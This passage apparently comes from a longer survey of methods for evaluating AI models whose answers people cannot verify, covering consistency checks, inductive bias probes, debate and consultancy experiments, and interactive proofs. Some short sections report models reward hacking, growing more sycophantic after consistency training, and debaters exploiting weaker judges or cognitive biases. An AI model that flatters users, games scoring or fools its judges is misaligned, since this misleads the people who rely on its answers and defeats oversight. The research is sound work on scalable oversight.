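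RumiFold has also produced a hypothesis that nobody has tested. DORIP1 is a protein that attaches to a dopamine receptor, and biologists haven't established that it is an enzyme. RumiFold's written answer was that DORIP1 cuts other proteins, although a separate classifier built on the same model gave that function a low score. The answer depended mainly on two amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but close together in the predicted structure. A laboratory could test whether DORIP1 cuts other proteins and, if it does, whether replacing either amino acid stops the cutting.

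## Testing models for consistency and for known laws

People who can't check an answer may still know a rule that the right answers must obey. A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers obey such a rule. For example, if a model classifies DORIP1 as an enzyme but as a non-enzyme when the question is reworded, people can tell that one of the answers must be wrong without knowing what DORIP1 does.

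Suppose a model gives a drug trial a 0.7 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of failure. The true chances must add up to 1, but the model's add up to 1.2, so at least one of its answers is too high by at least 0.1. Failing this check proves that the model made a mistake, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong. Passing proves very little, because a model that answers 0.7 and 0.3 passes even if the true chance of success is 0.1.

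*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to test AI systems whose answers people can't judge. The general method is to find inputs that are related in a known way, work out how the correct answers must then be related, and search for cases where the model's answers aren't related that way. Software engineers have long used the same method to test programs.

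### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play far better than any person, so people can't say whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But any beginner knows that turning the board around doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns (which move in only one direction) and castling isn't possible. Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), follows this rule and three others.

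| Change that shouldn't affect the score | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.05 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were very large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that deliberately looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures as random testing did, so random testing had made the engine look safer than it was.

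Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have chances that add up to 1 | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) over time do so | 42% | 16% |
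| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record. No reasonable standard would allow both decisions, even though lawyers can disagree about who deserves bail.

### What newer models do

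Recent models have mostly learned the simplest rules, but models in 2024 had not. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should sum to 1, more than half the time. A pair of answers counted as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6.

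They measured inconsistency by imagining a gambler who can bet at the model's odds. In the drug trial example, a gambler who bets against both outcomes, with half a unit on each, collects 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, pays out 0.50 whichever outcome happens, and keeps 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that the gambler could multiply this profit without limit by raising every stake, so the profit is a useful measure only if something limits the stakes.

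Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to one unit. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, measured by the biggest adjustment to any one answer. True probabilities are always consistent, so the model's worst error is at least as large as this profit. In the drug trial, the profit and the smallest change are both 0.1.

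Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of 14 events involving a stock's return the next day, such as a small rise or any fall, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that the worst of the Mistral model's 14 answers was off by at least 19.9 percentage points on average. Anyone could have calculated this before the market opened. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the answers ten times as inconsistent.

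The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although the differences in accuracy were small. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder test, in which models had to reason through a fact they could only infer. For example, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates whether the source is careful, then whether a claim it reported is true. Suppose the model puts the chance that the source is careful at 0.6, the chance that the claim is true at 0.9 if the source is careful, and at 0.5 if it is careless. Its answer for the claim should then be

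0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit another. He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Seven frontier models passed almost all of the simple checks. On the harder test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the correct ones by 0.34 on average, about four times its gap, so a consistency check would have missed most of its error. Some of this error was unavoidable, because many questions gave the evidence in words such as "usually" and the correct answer depended on the exact numbers behind them.

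The gaps were still useful for finding unreliable answers. Within every model, larger gaps correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since the two answers can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. An evaluator with no answer key could use the gap to decide which answers to have a laboratory check first.

Potash also reworded the questions to see which inconsistencies were noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gaps more than Gemini's.

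### Rules from science

Science supplies many rules of this kind, and they apply even to molecules that nobody has studied.

| Rule | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rotate a molecule. Its energy must stay the same, and the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. |
| Conservation of energy | Move an atom around a closed loop. The work done by the predicted forces must add up to zero. |
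| Units | Enter a volume as 2.75 millilitres and as 0.00275 litres. The predicted yield must be the same. |
| Notation | Write ethanol as CCO and as OCC, which mean the same in a common text notation. Every predicted property must match. |
| Reversal | Replace one amino acid with another and then change it back. The predicted changes in the protein's stability must cancel out. |

Language models often break the rule that changing the notation shouldn't change the answer. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it was represented in different ways. At least one of those predictions must be wrong, and a chemist can tell this without knowing the right answer.

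Passing these tests is much less informative than failing them. A model that predicts zero for every energy, force, yield and change in stability passes all five. Some chemistry models have rotational symmetry built into their design, so they pass the rotation test even before training.

The evaluator also has to be right about where a rule applies. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, but they can smell different or act differently as drugs. Requiring the same prediction for both is therefore a valid test of a model that predicts energy, but it would mark some correct answers as errors in a model that predicts smell.

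### A model of planetary orbits

A model can obey a law in a few tests without having learned it. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also answered other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits could likewise get from those predictions to Newton's law.

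They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. In new solar systems, the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. According to Newton, this depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

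F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

They gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

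As a control, they used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

This is an example of what Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. Many patterns fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of them. For the general test, they made up 100 quantities that depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the model on 100 examples of each. If the model organised orbits as Newton did, each copy should have made similar predictions for planets in similar states. Often the copies didn't, and they made similar predictions for planets in very different states.

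The method tests what a model does with a few examples of something new, so despite its name, it is quite different from the probes that researchers use on protein models. An ordinary probe would find forces in a model's internal states even if they played no part in how the model learned, but the model would still fail this test.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of this test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten true force values, which were not identified as forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law.

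### Was the orbit test fair?

One possible problem is that a planet's path gives almost no information about its mass, since light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit, and a model can't calculate the force without the mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, which is enough to work out the constant part of the formula. They also repeated the general test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do show which is heavier, and the model still failed. However, the control had a much easier task, because it received the masses and distances directly and the model had to infer them.

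Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial embedding. The model therefore had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of space, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone learn a law that depends on them.

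Liu and colleagues trained new models on the raw coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. What these models learned depended on how much of the orbit they received. With 100 earlier positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal states almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, it was the other way round. Standard physics explains why:

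next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions give every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The model therefore had to compute something equivalent to the force.

This shows that the original failure isn't inevitable for transformers, but not that the new models would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes and never checked how their models generalised from a few examples of force. Their systems were also simpler, with the same central mass every time. The models that received more of the orbit learned ellipses and made more accurate predictions, so an evaluator who chose the best predictor would have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's. Kepler's description isn't wrong about orbits, but it doesn't help with questions about force.

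Results from the board game Othello show that a model can score poorly on a consistency test and still have learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues measured whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and differently if they don't. On both measures, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both then learned to say which player had more pieces, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Among the trained models, those with better scores did tend to do better on such new tasks.

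Someone has to specify a law before testing whether a model has learned it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the greatest one for frontier science. For example, nobody can yet write down an equivalent of Newton's law that predicts which mutations cause disease.

### Known-good and known-bad cases

Evaluators increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, as ESMC's developers did when they used GPT-5 to describe their model's features. The system doing the checking also needs to be tested. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tests it on cases whose correct answers are already known, much as a chemist calibrates an instrument with known samples.

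The known-good sample was a student-style report on making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, with a yield of 55.5% that Lavinda had verified by hand. The known-bad samples were five versions of the report with errors, such as an impossible yield or a melting point that was too low. In July 2026, Lavinda gave each report to the free version of ChatGPT and asked for an evaluation. She then replied that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit.

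ChatGPT caught three of the five errors at first and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant. One of the two it had missed broke a conservation rule, because the report listed about a quarter of the hydrogen peroxide that the reaction needs but the same amount of product. The other was a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT had accepted the volume in litres, concluded that the peroxide would run out first, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. Correcting the unit brings the yield back to about 55.5%, but ChatGPT kept the 51.2% even after it noticed the wrong unit, so a model can evidently spot an error without repairing it.

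A checker that flags everything would find all five errors, so the known-good report is included to catch it. ChatGPT kept its correct calculation for this report but called the melting point "almost too good".

These results illustrate a method but can't establish how reliable ChatGPT is. Lavinda ran each version once, in six conversations about a single reaction, and judged the replies herself, knowing which report was which. The website didn't show which model was answering, and some versions differed from the original in more than the intended error. Even if the five errors were a random sample, catching three would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 15% to 95%.

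The method could still be useful where nobody knows the right answer. A chemist who can't predict the outcome of a new reaction can deliberately add a mass-balance error to the report and see whether the checker finds it.

### Training models to be consistent

If inconsistency reveals mistakes, an obvious next step is to train it away. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a model for giving two users different answers because they hold different opinions. Pres and colleagues would add a score φ for a whole set of related answers, which is 0 if they obey the rule and −1 if they break it. Training would then maximise

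usual training score + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They keep the usual score because a model could satisfy φ alone with vague answers that never contradict each other. They also concede that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

The results so far are mixed. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The training reduced some of these habits, such as exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, but made sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worse. They conclude that consistency training strengthens whatever is already stable in the model, and recommend testing for bad behaviour again afterwards.

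Making a model's answers consistent can improve their accuracy, but sometimes only slightly. If the model in the drug trial example changed its answers from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, its total squared error would fall by 0.02 whichever way the trial went, from 0.34 to 0.32 if it succeeded and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it failed.

In practice, even small gains may not appear. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. This made its forecasts more consistent on the rules it adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the rule relating the two fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 13% to 17%.

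Training a model to pass a check also makes passing weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose 95% of accurate models pass a check and 30% of inaccurate ones do. If a model is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, passing raises the chance that it is accurate from 50% to 76%. If training then raises the pass rate of inaccurate models to 95%, passing leaves that chance at 50%. A failure still proves that at least one answer is wrong, but there will be fewer failures.

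Evaluators can keep some rules out of training so that tests of those rules remain informative, and they should choose rules that are hard to satisfy by accident. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several checks, including those on opposites and rewording. That forecaster fails the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Results on this rule were also among the best predictors of accuracy, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 across two sets of questions. The correlations for the rule about opposites ranged from 0.67 on one set to −0.36 on the other.

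Even a large set of secret rules won't catch a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. The human simulator in the diamond story could be such a model, because its answers about the diamond, the vault and the robber could all fit together even when the robber fools the camera.

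## Experiments with judges who cannot verify the answer

People who can't work out an answer can still question the AI system that gave it, or listen to two systems argue about it. Researchers in *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, test whether such conversations lead people to the right answer.

In the standard design, researchers choose questions that experts can answer, give them to non-experts who have help from an AI, and score the non-experts' answers against the experts'. For example, they might ask a lawyer whether the fat-making protein TMEM68 still works without a particular histidine. Biochemists know that it doesn't, so researchers can easily mark the lawyer's answer. The lawyer stands in for a future biochemist who faces a question that no experiment has settled.

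Researchers using this design assume that whatever helps the lawyer also helps the biochemist. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require an answer key for questions that don't have one. They can only check indirectly, by seeing whether a method keeps working as the questions get harder.

### One adviser or two

Researchers mostly compare three arrangements. In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the researchers picked at random. On the TMEM68 question, the adviser might have to argue that a neighbouring amino acid would perform the histidine's function. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway, so a well-informed one would explain that the protein needs the histidine to carry out its reaction. In *debate*, one adviser argues that the protein would stop working, another argues that it wouldn't, and each can attack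 the other's case. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Whether a method improves on blind trust depends on the comparison used. A judge who believes every adviser scores 50% under consultancy, because the adviser is right half the time. Under open consultancy, the same judge is as accurate as the adviser. If that adviser is right 75% of the time, a method that brings judges to 65% accuracy does better than blind trust under consultancy but worse under open consultancy. Open consultancy is also closer to how people normally use AI.

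### Early results

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond one exchange with the model. Many people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

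That strategy can work well without any checking. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%. But if the model is right on 75% of all the questions and already knows everything the person knows, together they score only 75%, the same as the model alone. The advantage over the model alone therefore shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

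Experiments with debate have given mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that when only the debaters could read the source text, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. More skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse. Experiments in 2024 found the same advantage for debate when the text was hidden from judges, but when judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

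Hiding the text from the judge makes the results harder to apply to science. A debater can help the judge just by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen. With a protein embedding, everyone can see all the numbers, but nobody knows what they mean.

### An adviser that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied what people do when they know a model's answer and are aware that it is usually, but not always, correct. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of each person's four.

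Before the conversation, half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The other half had only the conversation, a form of open consultancy.

The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online, for a total of about 16 hours each. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. For instance, if the answer depended on the Lojban word for "cry", the list included a suggestion to look up that word.

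| Study | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | People before talking to the model | 55% |
| First | People after talking to the model | 69% |
| First | The same, after reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| First | The model alone | 75% |
| Second | Online research after reading the model's answer | 74% |
| Second | The same, with the model's suggested questions | 73% |
| Second | Online research with no AI (10 people) | 73% |
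| Second | The model alone | 75% |

No group did better than someone would have done by accepting every answer from the model. Neither form of extra help produced a reliable overall improvement over open consultancy. The two-sided arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, where improvement is most useful. But this result came from an exploratory analysis, and those questions were only a quarter of the total.

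In the first study, participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. They were in effect checking the model's replies for consistency, which can't catch wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

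In the second study, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who looks up four statements and finds them all correct may trust the conclusion more, even though the error is in a fifth. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the problem.

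Seeing the model's answer first may have done some harm. Of the ten people without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers with AI. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to settle the question.

These studies tested only simple kinds of help, and the models they used are now old. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions would lead a non-expert to useful information, and a current model could probably suggest better ones. But a current model would also be right more often, so judges using such help would find it harder to do better than judges who always accept the model's answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

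### Debate with human judges

More recent experiments with people have compared debate with the easier baseline, consultancy in which the adviser's side is random. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

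Judges in the consultancy sessions could only partly tell good arguments from bad ones. Those who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but those who started with the right answer still switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these beliefs and raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only modestly better than chance. After consultancy, accuracy was near 50%. Combining the judgments of small groups, with more weight given to confident members, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

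Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy after a debate. Across the debate and group experiments, judges were right 61% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An evaluator could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a laboratory. But Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. If some of the "true" statements were wrong, the scores partly measure agreement with the researchers.

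A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's habits of thought. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side's case involved a cognitive bias. It reports that 119 of 188 judges (63%) sided with the biased debater, and that only 55 could identify that debater afterwards. Eight other judges based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, and only two of them chose the biased side. Looking for inconsistencies may protect judges, but eight people are very weak evidence.

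### When the judges are models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy, but all of their judges were language models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic then stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and a computer could check its verdict.

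Judges were scored with *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | How often the judge did its own checking: consultancy | How often the judge did its own checking: debate |
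|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover correct verdicts. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Because both problems occurred together, five pairings can't show which mattered more. The size of the first gain is also uncertain, since it fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

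Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals. Most of the improvement was in rejecting wrong solutions. This matters if developers use the verdicts to train a model, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for its mistake.

This result has limited relevance to science because it depends on the judge checking claims. A person can work through a short program with a test input, but not the folding of a protein. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could point out small, checkable problems in a scientific proposal, such as a hidden assumption about causes, but they didn't test this.

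Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, leaving out the computer-checkable tasks, and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to gain from debate than the human participants did.

When developers train models through debate, the debaters can also learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made a model less likely to earn high scores without solving the task properly. Its judge was a weaker model, and the study says that debaters trained this way will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. It also cautions that results may differ for questions that involve values or have no clear right answer.

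### Explanations that people can check

Research on AI explanations suggests that the same condition applies to people. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Suppose an AI system states that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this. If the system also draws the route, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall.

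An accurate account of how the model reached its answer often doesn't help a person check the answer. For example, a model might predict that a protein is an enzyme and highlight the amino acids that most influenced the prediction, but a non-expert can't tell from the highlights whether the prediction is right. Conversely, the drawn route is useful even if the system found it by a completely different process.

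Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results and checked whether people given AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 results, people given explanations didn't. In three, they did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked too. They also did in the remaining five, which Fok and Weld judged to be the only results where the explanation let people check the answer.

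The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable. One of the five is the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which may have succeeded because people answered questions they already knew the answers to. Still, the pattern is consistent with Recchia and colleagues' later results, in which explanations and research suggestions mostly failed to help on unfamiliar subjects.

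Some explanations let a judge confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. In science, an explanation can also make an answer testable in a laboratory even when the reader can't check it. RumiFold's hypothesis about DORIP1, for example, won't convince a careful reader, but a biochemist can test it.

### How many checks are enough

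Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. They borrow the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may lie. The verifier doesn't need to see how the prover works or understand its whole argument. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency".

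In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions mustn't overlap. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails. With J requirements, a bad schedule therefore passes one random check with probability at most

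q = 1 − 1/J

People also make mistakes. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and a bad schedule passes n such checks with probability at most q̄ⁿ. This holds however cleverly the model answers, because its answers can't change the list, the records or the random choice.

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991. The organiser would need 332 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, so it would be easier to check all 100 requirements. Long reviews also make her more likely to reject good schedules. If she makes one mistake in a hundred checks and each mistake makes a good schedule look bad, a good schedule will pass 300 checks only about 5% of the time.

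The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test whether a large table of numbers C is the product of tables A and B, a reviewer can multiply both sides of AB = C by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests, each with a new random list, at most about 3% of the time. Similarly, if more than 10% of a model's million predicted energies are wrong, a chemist who recalculates 29 of them at random will find an error more than 95% of the time.

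These checks work only if the claim breaks into parts and we know the chance that a randomly chosen part will expose an error. A list of predicted energies meets that condition. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for the claim that a genetic variant causes disease, so we can't calculate how much a hundred reassuring answers should raise our confidence in it. Zhang and colleagues also haven't tested whether people carry out these checks reliably, and their values for human error are assumptions.

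The simulations used language models as both questioner and answerer, conversing freely without the random checks that the theorem requires. The results bear on whether success with easier questions carries over to harder ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones without revision. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones.

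Haiku's approval was good evidence that an answer was correct on the first set, but worthless on the second. Someone who had tested this method only on GPQA Diamond would have had no warning of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the harder set, accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Still, a method that works on questions experts can answer evidently may not work on harder ones.

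### Reaching the truth and agreeing with the AI

Most of these experiments measure whether judges reach the correct answer, not whether the AI's judgment matches the judges'. In consultancy and debate, researchers usually tell each adviser which side to argue, so the AI's own answer doesn't affect the score.

Even when the AI's answers are recorded, we can learn little about how often it agrees with the judges from their two accuracy figures alone. Suppose judges are right on 70 of 100 two-choice questions and the AI is right on 75. They agree on 45 questions if they never make a mistake on the same one, and on 95 if the judges are wrong wherever the AI is wrong.

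Agreement with experts can also be a poor measure of correctness. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same legal cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. It followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions were more like students' decisions than judges'.

Rising agreement with a model isn't enough to show that its judgments match ours either. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the average probability that people gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. They moved towards its wrong answers too, though less than towards its right ones. Much of the increase came from people trusting the model, which doesn't show that they would have reached its conclusions by themselves.

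A test of whether an AI system matches people's informed judgment would have to separate what people learn from what the AI persuades them to believe. Researchers could record the AI's answer before any argument begins and keep it from the participants. They would then use sources independent of that AI to teach the participants the relevant concepts and show them the evidence and the best case for each side. They would compare the participants' judgments with the AI's answer and with each other, because disagreement among participants limits how closely any system could match them (the noise ceiling). Asking people whether they think the AI agrees with them would not be a substitute, because people tend to project their own views onto AI systems.

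Such a study could include questions without an answer key, such as which of two molecules is more worth pursuing, because it would compare the AI's answers with those of informed people. It would still need some questions that have known answers and that the AI gets wrong. If well-taught participants gave the same wrong answers as the AI, that would show that their informed judgment really matched the AI's and that it was mistaken.

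## Teaching a model's concepts to human experts

To compare a model's judgments with people's informed judgments, researchers first have to teach people the concepts the model has learned, which may not have names. If experts can learn such a concept, apply it to new cases and then endorse it, they share the model's judgment, even if they would have rejected it beforehand.

People can learn a concept without endorsing it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring how well someone understands a model's concept by how accurately they predict the way the model applies it to new examples. Suppose a chemist studies a model's choices between pairs of molecules. Afterwards she can predict 90% of its new choices, but would make only 55% of them herself. Researchers therefore need to ask experts separately what the model would choose and what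 they would choose themselves.

Teaching is an old standard for machine learning. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, trace it to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who distinguished three grades of learning system in 1988. A weak system improves with data, and a strong one also outputs what it learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system makes people better at the task. Ai and colleagues measure this with two randomly chosen groups:

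effect of teaching = average score after the system's explanations − average score after studying examples alone

The second group matters because people also improve through practice.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

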